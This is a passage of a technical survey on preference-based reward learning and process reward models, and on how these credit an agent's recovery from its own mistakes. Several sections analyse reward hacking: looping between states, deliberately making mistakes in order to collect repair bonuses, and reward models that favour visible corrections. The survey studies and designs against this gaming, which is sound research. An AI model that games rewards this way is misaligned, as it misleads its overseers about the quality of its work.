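The researchers also learned reward functions from the human choices and computed the best policy for each. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model's average return was usually a little higher. The partial return model did better than the theory might suggest, partly because Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons, in which some segments ended the task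 early, purely to improve that model's results. Without that batch, the partial return model did worse than a van moving at random.

In another experiment, on 100 randomly generated grids, each model generated its own labels and then learned from them. The regret model did better at every dataset size, so its advantage doesn't come only from matching human preferences more closely.

Generalizing from this study to long agent runs is a fairly large step. The participants knew the reward function, the van always moved as directed, and most segments lasted three moves. However, good play was hard to work out, which should have put the regret model at a disadvantage. The study also didn't examine recoveries specifically, but later work on computer and robot agents does.

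### Teaching people how to judge

People's choices may depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to move people towards one model or the other in the same delivery task. Some participants saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these and practised with feedback, then judged segments from either the delivery task or a new spaceship task. For the last group, only the question changed. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each model's, assuming the model always picks the segment with the better score.

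| Change | Partial return: control | Partial return: after change | Regret: control | Regret: after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Train in the same task | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Train, then judge a new task | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Reword the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Without any intervention, people's choices were closer to regret than to partial return in all four experiments. People trained in the same task also agreed more with the regret rule, at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 for partial return. But partial return was easier to teach. Training towards regret had no effect on choices in the spaceship task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants reported more difficulty concentrating. There was also less room for improvement. Apart from the experiment that displayed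 the numbers, each condition had only nine or ten people, so small differences in the table mean little.

The partial return training included the instruction to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more in the future. This is very bad advice for judging recoveries, because the benefit of an undo lies almost entirely in the future. People trained in the same task followed partial return much more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices still performed poorly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the identifiability problem. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also shifted choices towards partial return, which suggests that a carelessly worded question could remove information about recovery from a dataset.

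### Learning a policy from regret

Regret is awkward to use in training because it depends on V, the value of the best play, and V changes whenever the estimated reward changes. Knox and colleagues approximated it using a fixed set of policies, which was practical on small grids. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids calculating it.

They add a bonus to the training objective for keeping the policy's choices varied, with weight β. Under this objective, a known result links the best policy π directly to the advantage:

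A(s, a) = β log π(a | s).

An action's advantage is thus just its log-probability under the best policy, multiplied by β. The regret model's score for a segment is the sum of its advantages, so Hejna and colleagues substitute log-probabilities for them and train the policy on

loss = −log σ( β Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over w − β Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over l ),

where w is the preferred segment and l the rejected one. (The full version also discounts later steps.) They prove that with unlimited labels from judges who follow regret, this recovers the best policy. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which rules out adding a constant to every score.

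The loss closely resembles the trajectory-level DPO loss. If the objective penalises drift from the starting policy π₀ instead of rewarding variety, each log π becomes log π − log π₀, and the two losses have the same form. The regret derivation justifies using this loss on segments that start in different places and end before the task is finished.

In MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, contrastive preference learning matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With denser preference data, it beat them on five of six tasks. These results show that the method works beyond simple grid environments, but they don't separately measure how it handles recovery from mistakes.

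Credit assignment within a segment remains a problem. If a judge prefers "undo, right step" to "right step, wrong step", the loss also pushes down the probability of the right step in the rejected segment. Other comparisons have to correct this, as with whole runs, though a short segment has fewer right steps to penalise by mistake. Hejna and colleagues also note that with limited data many policies can fit equally well, including policies that favour actions absent from the data. If no labelled segment contains a particular repair, the loss gives little guidance about that repair.

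### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most engineers fit reward models as if people judged partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge regret instead. The fitting procedure finds the step scores that best explain people's choices, so in that case it will learn an approximation of the advantage, and the engineers will mistake it for a reward.

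Treating these scores as rewards is harmless if the fit is perfect. Every optimal action scores zero and every other action scores less, so maximising the total still leads to the best policy. It can even make learning easier, because the score shows immediately whether an action was good. In the toy task, the agent would lose 2 points as soon as it made the mistake, instead of getting a lower total at the end. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the standard method works so well even though it uses a poor model of human choices.

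An imperfect fit can be dangerous when an agent can make a mistake and undo it. Comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine the constant, so the learned scores might all be too high by, say, 1.5. The mistake then scores −0.5 and the undo +1.5. An agent that adds up these scores gains 1 point each time it makes the mistake and undoes it, so it has no reason to finish.

Knox and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. They looked for loops, sequences of actions that return to the same state, and predicted that an agent would avoid finishing if any loop had a positive total and rush to finish if all loops had negative totals. In 75 of 1,080 training runs, treating the advantage as a reward gave a different result from choosing the action with the highest advantage. They correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those runs. Including segments that continue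 after the task ends, where every further step is worth zero, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The same argument explains more simply how chatbots learn from preferences. Treating each response as a complete episode is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because the conversation continues. If the scores are advantages, they already include the later consequences, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct. Adding up such a model's scores over an agent's run, as if each were a separate reward, would cause problems.

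### Judges who don't know the best play

The regret model assumes that judges can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely where people lack expertise, and a judge who misses a mistake will misjudge its regret. The model also assumes that judges value a state by what a perfect agent could do from there, but someone who has just watched an agent fail repeatedly may not.

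*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the perfect agent in the formula with the agent the judge has in mind. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but choosing it could be disastrous if the trained car drives worse than the judge assumed.

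This changes what a repair is worth. Imagine an agent that plays the toy task perfectly, except that after the mistake it undoes it with probability p and otherwise continues as F did. From the error state, R's ending is worth 6 and F's is worth −2, so the state is worth 8p − 2 to this agent. The advantages are then 8p − 10 for the mistake and 8 − 8p for the undo:

| Chance that the agent repairs the mistake | Advantage of the mistake | Advantage of the undo |
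|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | +4 |
| 15% | −8.8 | +6.8 |

So recovery earns no bonus only if the judge expects perfect play. A judge who thinks the agent will probably miss its mistake should be impressed when the agent catches it, but should also treat the mistake as more serious. The advantages of the mistake and the recovery always add up to −2, so making a mistake and repairing it still has a negative total. The last row may be realistic for some agents, since Kimi-K3 rarely recognised the errors in its own failed runs.

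Some evidence suggests that people judge this way. Dandekar and colleagues showed participants a video of a simulated car driving well or badly, then asked them to compare faster and more cautious driving. People who had seen the bad driver chose caution more often than those who had seen the good one (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). But the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

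Judges may not always do better by matching their expectations to the agent's ability. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues made the agent's moves unreliable and varied how unreliable the judge believed them to be. At a noise level of 0.5, the average return was −7.36 when the judge's belief was accurate and −8.45 when the judge assumed perfect control. But at a noise level of 0.1, the accurate belief gave only 1.47, while assuming perfect control gave 3.11. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judging unfinished reasoning consider both its likely continuation and the best alternative, which would put them between the two models.

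### A model between the two

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a compromise in which a segment's score is the reward collected before its last step, plus the return the judge expects from that step onwards if the current agent continues. This requires less of the judge, who only has to predict how well the agent they are watching will do and doesn't need to know the best possible play. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a closely related score, the bootstrapped return, which adds the rewards so far to the value anticipated from the final state.

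Neither score subtracts the value of the starting state, so a recovery can score lower just because it starts further from the goal. For example, if the agent is expected to play perfectly afterwards and there is no discounting, "undo, right step", which goes from four steps away to two, scores 6, while the last two steps of a clean run score 8. Judges would then choose the recovery only 12% of the time, although both segments have zero regret.

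This isn't a serious problem for the training method in *SP3O*. Assmus and colleagues prove that when segments come from the current agent, the average training update points in the same direction as one calculated from complete runs. A segment's starting position adds noise to the comparisons but doesn't systematically favour any action. However, someone who used the labels to judge individual segments would undervalue repairs that began in bad positions.

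The paper also explains why segments should be neither very short nor very long. Suppose judges can watch N steps in total, in segments of L steps, and their predictions of the future are off by at most ν. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good the agent is stays below

(1 / (1 − γ)) √( L log(2/δ) / N ) + γᴸ⁻¹ ν,

where γ is the discount factor. Longer segments increase the first term because judges see fewer of them. Shorter segments increase the second because each judgment depends more on guessing what comes next. In a simulated running task, the best length did increase with the number of steps that judges could watch.

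At the longest time horizon, *SP3O* did better than methods that compare whole trajectories in all three robot tasks tested, for at least one segment length, with the same amount of behaviour shown to the judge. But the judge was a program that used the actual reward from the rest of the recorded run as its prediction of the future. A person who sees an agent undo a mistake just before the clip ends has to guess whether the agent will finish the task.

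## The view that every step needs its own score

When people compare whole runs or segments, the training algorithm has to work out which steps deserve the credit. A process reward model scores every step instead. It reads a run up to step t and outputs a number q between 0 and 1 for that step. Engineers train it on step labels, with y = 1 for a good step and y = 0 for a bad one, by reducing

loss = −[ y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q) ],

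averaged over the labelled steps.

Step scores are attractive mainly because an agent can learn from them even when every run fails. With GRPO, an agent learns nothing from a group of runs that all fail, because their returns are the same. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, give this as a reason for scoring steps. Step scores can also guide a search by showing which of several unfinished attempts is worth continuing.

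Scoring every step requires deciding how to label the steps that come after an error. Most research on scoring steps concerns written maths solutions, where a step is a few lines of reasoning. Older language models rarely corrected themselves, so the steps after the first error were usually wrong too. The question therefore rarely arose with those models, but it does with agents and models that check their own work.

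### Once wrong, always wrong

One view is that an attempt stays wrong once it contains an error. Annotators for PRM800K, a widely used collection of human step labels, stopped at the first error in each solution, so the data contain no labels for steps that correct an error. ProcessBench, a common test of process reward models, likewise tests whether models can find the first wrong step.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the rule formally. Let e(t) be 1 if the first t steps contain a logical error and 0 if they don't. Adding steps can't remove an error, so for a run of T steps

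e(t + 1) ≥ e(t) and e(T) = max( e(1), …, e(T) ).

For R, the attempt that makes a mistake and recovers, the values are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Neither undoing the mistake nor reaching the goal returns the value to 0. R ends with the same label as F, the attempt that ignores its mistake and falsely reports success, so a reward model that had learned this rule perfectly would not score R higher than F.

Jia, Fang and colleagues reasonably limit the definition to reasoning without self-correction. Runs like R would also disrupt their training method, which uses no step labels. The method averages the error probabilities the model predicts after each step, giving more weight to higher ones, and trains the model so that this average matches whether the final answer was wrong. R's answer is right, so training lowers all the probabilities and pushes hardest on the highest. If the model has detected the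 mistake, the highest probabilities are those from the mistake onwards, so the model learns from R not to treat it as a mistake.

They tested something similar by replacing up to 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones still labelled "correct". The ProcessBench score, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This is reassuring for maths, but most of the successful coding runs in Zhao and colleagues' study contained a repaired error, a larger share than the 20% tested here.

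Jia, Fang and colleagues also sketch a fix they haven't tested, which is to delete retracted steps from the solution, score what remains and check whether the error probability has gone down. R's undo would then get credit. This suits a proof better than an agent's run, because crossing out a line removes it completely, while cancelling an order may leave a charge on someone's card. For an agent, the reward model would have to determine which remaining effects matter.

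Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use a probabilistic version of the rule. Let h(t) be the chance that step t puts the attempt into a wrong state, given that it wasn't in one before. The chance that the attempt is still sound after t steps is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and step t earns a reward of log(1 − h(t)), which is never positive. If the model gives R's mistake an h of 0.9, that step earns −2.3 and S(t) can't rise above 0.1 afterwards, however good the repair. Zhang and colleagues define a wrong state as one from which the attempt can no longer reach the right answer. Taken literally, this means that R's mistake should have an h of 0, because the agent could still succeed. So the mistake either counts against R permanently or doesn't count at all.

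The first-error rule does much less harm when it applies only to failed runs. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives every step of a successful run a reward of 1, even if the run contained errors. In a failed run, the steps before the first error get a smaller reward α and the rest get 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each step's reward. With one run each like C, R and F, α = 0.5 and steps of equal length, every step of C and R gets +0.29. F's correct first step gets −0.21 (one version of the method raises this to 0) and its other steps get −0.71. The mistake gets −0.21 on average across R and F. The method gives no credit for repairs in runs that later fail for some other reason, because every step after the first error gets the same penalty as the error.

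Liu and colleagues found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of 3,000 failed maths solutions, and these good beginnings made up 34% of the solution on average. They also looked at competition problems that a model had failed in all 32 attempts. For 8 of the 30 problems in the set, continuing from a good beginning produced a correct answer at least once. This suggests that the beginnings were worth keeping, but each one was given 32 more attempts, so some of the successes may have come from the extra attempts alone.

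### Scoring the chance of success

The other common rule scores a step by how likely the attempt is to succeed from there. A model writes K continuations from that point, and the label depends on how many reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a soft label, the share of continuations that succeed, from a hard label, which is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

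The table compares the first-error rule with the expected soft label for R, again using an agent that plays the toy task perfectly except that it only sometimes repairs the mistake. The best possible score is 1.

| Step of R | First-error rule | Chance of success, if the agent repairs 15% of such mistakes | Chance of success, if it repairs 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong step | 0 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
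| Undo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last three steps | 0 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The chance of success falls at the mistake and rises again at the undo, as a score for recovery should. Unlike regret, it doesn't count the two wasted steps, so R ends with the same score as C.

In the last column, a wrong step scores almost as high as a right one if the agent usually fixes it later, which is the opposite of the first-error rule's fault. Hard labels make this much worse. With eight continuations, an agent that repairs the mistake only 15% of the time will succeed at least once in 73% of cases (1 − 0.85⁸), and in all of those cases the wrong step gets a label of 1.

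Xie and colleagues describe a solution that factorises 10101 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A reward model trained on hard labels gave the mistaken step 88.9 out of 100.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on who continues from it. That seems right for a reward model that will score other agents, which may be worse at repairs. But if the scores train the same agent that wrote the continuations, a mistake it nearly always fixes barely lowers its chance of final success. The danger is that the mistake can do damage the final check misses, while the penalty for making it shrinks towards zero as the agent gets better at repairs.

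The labels can also be too low, because a weak model may fail from a good step. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, had two models continue the same 1,000 solutions. The resulting hard labels matched for only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions.

The method needs a lot of compute too. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps with eight continuations each. For an agent, the environment would also have to be restored to the right state before each continuation. Labelling a single 300-call computer task with eight continuations from each call would take 2,400 further runs.

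### Labelling what comes after a mistake

Yang and colleagues tested whether existing process reward models undervalue self-correction. They collected one set of maths solutions without errors and another in which the model made errors and then corrected them. All the solutions ended with the right answer. The table shows how often three reward models classified the solutions as correct.

| Reward model | No errors | Corrected errors |
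|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Solutions with corrections are probably longer too, which may explain some of the drop but seems unlikely to explain all 52 points. MathShepherd did worst even though its training labels were based on the chance of success, which should credit repairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that reward models like these struggle because their training data contain shorter solutions with little self-correction, which would leave the labelling rule few repairs to credit and so limit its benefit.

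Yang and colleagues propose two rules for labelling the steps after an error. Error propagation marks a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or trying something new. Error cessation marks a step right if it corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach. R's labels become 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and F's become 1, 0, 0, 0. This seems the most sensible labelling of the two runs so far, because it marks the mistake as wrong in both and credits the steps after it only in the run where the agent fixed it.

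Applying the rules correctly requires a capable model. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, and human checkers accepted 96% of its step judgments, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. A reward model trained on o1's labels chose a correct answer from 64 candidates on 81.6% of problems in a standard maths test, compared with 77.8% for the best alternative.

Most of that gain may not come from the labels on later steps. In a smaller version of the experiment, training on the same solutions but using only the steps up to the first error lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 78.0%. Adding solutions to make up for the missing labels brought it back to 79.2%. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the full labels did better, but by only one or two problems. Labelling the later steps clearly makes each solution more useful for training. It's less clear that these labels teach the reward model something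 about repairs that it couldn't learn otherwise, and choosing between finished solutions isn't a very direct test of that.

Xie and colleagues get similar labels by correcting the success-chance rule. For each continuation that reaches the right answer, a language model checks whether a later step explicitly corrects step t. If one does, they count the continuation as a failure when they label step t. In the toy task, every successful continuation from R's mistake has to undo it, so the mistake's label drops to 0. After the undo, nothing is left to correct, so the undo's label stays at 1.

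The correction brought the labels closer to human judgments from PRM800K. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, it raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by 3 to 16 points, depending on which model wrote the continuations. The largest improvement was from 0.52 to 0.69. Accuracy was still only 67% to 69%, so about a third of the labels disagreed with the human judgments.

Cleaner labels raised the reward model's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. The score reached 57.4 after further rounds of training in which the model's own scores replaced labels that it strongly disagreed with. Its score for the step that called 481 prime fell from 88.9 to 42.6, and then to 35.8. When the reward model chose among eight solutions, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, but taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8%. ProcessBench tests only for the first error, so these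 results show that the reward model got better at spotting mistakes but don't show whether it learned to credit repairs. Xie and colleagues didn't use the reward model in reinforcement learning.

### Separate chances of breaking and repairing

Gan and colleagues build repair into the reward model itself. For each step, their model estimates a break probability a(t), the chance that the step spoils a sound attempt, and a repair probability b(t), the chance that it fixes a spoiled one. If g(t) is the probability that the attempt is sound after step t, then

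g(t) = g(t − 1) × (1 − a(t)) + (1 − g(t − 1)) × b(t),

starting from g(0) = 1. Suppose the model gives R's mistake a break probability of 0.9 and the undo a repair probability of 0.8, and thinks the other steps change nothing. The scores are then 1, 0.1, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82. If the repair probability were always zero, the score would stay at 0.1 to the end.

The model learns from human step labels in PRM800K, which train g(t) wherever they exist, and from labels for the final answer, which train g(T). The final label also trains the break and repair probabilities at earlier steps, because g(T) depends on all of them.

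When a run like R succeeds, training on the final label can raise g(T) in two ways. It can raise b, the repair probability of the undo, or lower a, the break probability of the mistake, which amounts to treating the mistake as harmless. The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-odds of b is b/(1 − a) times as large in magnitude as the gradient with respect to the log-odds of a. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the ratio is 8, so training mostly raises the repair probability. If the model is unsure about the mistake, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the ratio is 0.2, so training mostly lowers the break probability. A model therefore has to recognise errors fairly well before it can learn much about repairs from successful runs. This is a good reason to combine PRM800K's labels, which show where errors begin, with final answers, which provide evidence about what happens next.

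Gan and colleagues measured the value of the repair term by training a version with every repair probability set to zero. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9% in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It fell by only 0.8 points when choosing among finished solutions. It makes sense that repairs matter more in beam search, because the search would discard R just after its mistake or its undo if the score stayed low.

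They also used the scores in reinforcement learning, but only for problems where every sampled solution failed.

| Training | Average accuracy on six maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| GRPO alone | 63.0% |
| GRPO with an ordinary step classifier | 59.0% |
| GRPO with break and repair scores | 65.4% |
| The same, with repair set to zero | 63.2% |

Removing the repair term eliminated nearly all of the 2.4-point improvement over plain GRPO. The improvement is small, but this is the most direct evidence so far that crediting repairs within a run can improve training. Adding step scores can also be worse than having none, as when the ordinary classifier wiped out GRPO's gains.

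These experiments all use written reasoning. If an agent says it has restored a file, a model that reads only that statement may assign a high repair probability even if the file is still missing.

### Would paying for repairs teach agents to err?

As with the loops described earlier, an agent can gain reward by making mistakes on purpose if repairing them adds more reward than making them takes away. A bonus for progress can create this incentive.

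Suppose an engineer adds a bonus of 3 to the toy task's rewards for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal, with no extra penalty for steps away from it. C takes four steps towards the goal and R takes five, because the undo counts as one. R now scores one point higher than C, and every extra round of "wrong step, undo" adds another point. Each round loses 2 points to step penalties, so R scores higher than C if the bonus is above 2 and lower if it is below 2.

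The remedy is to charge for the step away as much as the agent earns for the step back. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the general method, potential-based reward shaping, in 1999. The engineer chooses a potential function Φ that says how promising each state is, and replaces the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

r + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the added terms sum to the potential at the end of a run minus the potential at the start. Any loop that returns to the same state adds zero. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal under the original one.

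In the last row of the table, Φ is −3 times the distance to the goal.

| Reward | C | R | Each extra "wrong step, undo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Plus 3 for each step closer | 6 + 12 = 18 | 4 + 15 = 19 | +1 |
| Plus the change in potential | 6 + 12 = 18 | 4 + 12 = 16 | −2 |

With the change in potential, the undo still scores 3, so the agent gets immediate feedback that it was a good move. But the mistake scores -3, so C stays ahead of R by 2, as it was originally.

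This protection is weaker when a learned reward model supplies the potential. The model's input includes the whole history, so the agent never quite returns to the same state after a repair. Suppose the model gives a clean run a final score of 0.90 and a visibly corrected one 0.95, because corrections look careful. The agent would then gain an extra 0.05 by deliberately making a mistake and correcting it. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every run removes this incentive, but the reward for success then has to come from another source.

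Zhang and colleagues use log S(t) as the potential and can train the agent without checking the final answer. The rewards over a run then add up to log S(T), the reward model's estimate of success. The agent can't gain reward by making mistakes on purpose and fixing them, since no step's reward is above zero, but the guarantee about optimal policies doesn't protect against errors in that estimate.

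### A recovery bonus in use

Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) give an explicit bonus for recovery in *Beyond Reward Scoring*. They train two models, a Critic and a Generator, to judge which of two responses people preferred for a given image and instruction. The Critic judges first, the Generator reads its reasoning and gives its own judgment, and the Critic then revises. Each judgment gets +1 if it matches the human label and −1 if it doesn't.

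If the Critic corrects a wrong first judgment, the revision earns an extra 0.5, and so does the Generator if it was right. If the Critic changes a right judgment to a wrong one, the revision loses an extra 1, and the Generator loses 2 if it was right. The table lists the rewards when the Generator is right.

| Critic's first judgment, then revision | First judgment | Generator | Revision | Total |
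|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Wrong, right | −1 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | +1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Wrong, wrong | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Deliberately making a wrong first judgment lowers the total reward, because the error loses 2 and the two bonuses together return only 1. The Critic's own total falls from 2 to 0.5. A further reward for judging correctly in both orders of presentation makes the loss from a deliberate error even larger.

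The training method adds another safeguard by rewarding each judgment separately. The Critic's first judgment receives +1 or −1 regardless of what follows, so a later bonus can't reinforce an earlier error. An agent trained on the total return over a run lacks this protection, so the bonus must be smaller than the total reward lost through the mistake.

In the 4-billion-parameter version, the Critic's revised judgments were less accurate than its first ones. If it had been making errors deliberately so that it could correct them, the revisions should have been more accurate, so it doesn't appear to have been doing this. Zou and colleagues think the Generator's feedback sometimes led the Critic to change a correct judgment, despite the penalty. At least in this case, unnecessary corrections were a more immediate problem than deliberate errors.

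Training can also reward a repair without rewarding the mistake by starting the comparison after the mistake. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses two training stages. The first uses Step-DPO, an existing method that compares a right step with a wrong one after the same correct beginning, which discourages the mistake. The second adds the wrong step to the shared beginning. The preferred continuation points out the error and corrects it, while the rejected one continues without correcting it. This repeats the comparison between R and F, with the mistake on both sides.

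The second stage used 8,416 pairs, which the researchers built from existing data by joining a known correct step to a phrase that signals a correction. This stage raised the average accuracy of all seven models they tried by 0.1 to 2.3 points over Step-DPO alone, across four maths and science tests. The gains tended to be smaller for newer models, possibly because these corrected themselves more often before the training.

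## The view that practice in error states matters more than the reward

A reward can teach an agent to undo a mistake only if the agent sometimes reaches the error state and tries to undo the mistake there. Many agents first learn by copying an expert's runs, which contain few repairs because a good expert makes few mistakes. On this view, agents recover badly because they have had little training in the situations their own mistakes create, and a better reward model would not change that. Bang and colleagues found that current computer-use agents lack both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own, and suggested further training on error states.

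### How small errors compound

The idea is older than language-model agents. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state of the expert's runs. Once the policy acts for itself, its own actions determine which states it meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse what can go wrong. Take a task of T steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured in states the expert visits. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell had already shown that

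J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where π* is the expert. At each of the T steps, the learner has a chance ε of departing from the expert's path. After that it may be in states it never trained on, and it can lose up to 1 on every remaining step. In a 100-step task, a learner that copies the expert correctly 99.9% of the time could still incur an extra cost of up to 10. The bound is tight, because there are tasks on which the cost really does grow with the square of the length. These are tasks where the learner never finds its way back.

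The linear bound measures ε in the states that the learner itself visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

To see why, suppose the learner takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest. Giving the learner one more step adds at most u, and only if its action differs from the expert's, which happens with probability ε on average. Going from an all-expert run to an all-learner run takes T of these changes. In the toy task, a repairable mistake adds two steps, so u is 2. With the same ε and T as before, the bound on the number of extra steps falls from 10 to 0.2.

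If the expert acts optimally, u is the largest regret of any single action. When a mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T, which makes the linear bound no better than the quadratic one. The improvement therefore depends on an expert that can recover with little loss and a learner that copies it well in error states.

Ross and colleagues' Dataset Aggregation (DAgger) algorithm trains the learner in those states. It first trains a policy on the expert's runs. Then, in each of several rounds, the policy acts, the expert labels every state it visits with the action the expert would have taken, and the algorithm retrains the policy on all the labels collected so far. If the learner takes the wrong second step in the toy task, the expert labels the next state "undo", and the policy trains on that label rather than on the wrong step.

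Errors don't always compound, however. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. They assume that the expert is deterministic, that the learner's class of policies includes the expert's, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. The learner then falls short of the expert by at most about T log|Π| / n, where n is the number of expert runs and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Roughly, n runs are enough to rule out any policy that departs from the expert in more than a fraction of about log|Π| / n of its runs, and the learner falls short by at most T in each run where it departs. Without further assumptions about the policy class, asking the expert about the learner's own states can't improve on this bound.

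These assumptions fit language-model agents poorly. A small model copying a much larger one probably can't represent the larger model's policy exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) shows that in this case next-token prediction errors do grow with length. Language models also usually choose their actions partly at random, and Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert does this. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that labelling the learner's own states can take fewer expert labels than behaviour cloning, again provided that the expert can recover with little loss. So there is good reason to expect errors to compound in agents, but the theory doesn't determine by how much.

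### Coding agents that copy an expert

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured the drift in coding agents. They turned each run's history into a vector with an embedding model, then compared a student's histories with those of the expert it had learned to imitate. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that.

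To correct this, they let the student start each run and switched to the expert at a random turn. They kept the runs that passed the software's tests and trained a 32-billion-parameter student on the expert's part, leaving the student's steps out of the loss. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, a student trained on 961 corrected runs and 961 ordinary expert runs fixed 23 more bugs than one trained on 2,000 ordinary expert runs. Adding more expert runs to the mix raised the success rate to 40.0%, from 31.2% before this training. When the student also trained on its own part of the corrected runs, success was only 31.8%, so nearly all the benefit disappeared. Run R from the toy task has the same problem, because crediting the whole run encourages the mistake along with the undo.

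Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm. At each turn either the student or a stronger teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher supplies the target action at every turn, even when the student acts, and the loss contains no reward. A 4-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 27.3% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 22.9% when trained on the teacher's own successful runs. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%. Li and colleagues also compared the student's action probabilities with the teacher's in states the student had reached. Late in training, the student trained on the teacher's runs began to diverge from the teacher again, while the DAgger student did not.

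These agents all began their tests in error-free states, so they may have improved by making fewer mistakes. Showing that they got better at repairing mistakes requires a test that begins in an error state.

### Taking over a run that has already gone wrong

CUA-Recovery, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, provides such a test for computer-use agents. They chained together tasks from MyPCBench, a simulated desktop with 17 web applications, so that the result of one task became an input to the next. For every chain, a program computed the correct value at each step. Six agents attempted the chains, and the researchers compared each failed run with the correct values to find its root cause. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each test contained exactly one mistake.

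An agent then takes over the run 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause. It sees the earlier history as its own, gets no warning and has up to 100 further steps. The test set contains 2,250 of these states from 100 tasks, and people checked all of them. In the main experiment, each agent took over its own failed runs and had three tries at each state.

The highest completion rate at any takeover point was 25.5%, which GPT 5.5 reached at 20 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 reached at most 7.7%, and none of the three smaller open models exceeded 6.4%. From a clean start on MyPCBench, GPT 5.5 had solved 85.0% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 had solved 68.9%. Some of this gap comes from the choice of tasks, because the chains are longer than the original tasks and each agent faced only tasks it had already failed. The 25.5% figure is also imprecise, because GPT 5.5 failed so rarely that it supplied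 only 69 of the 2,250 states, spread over six takeover points.

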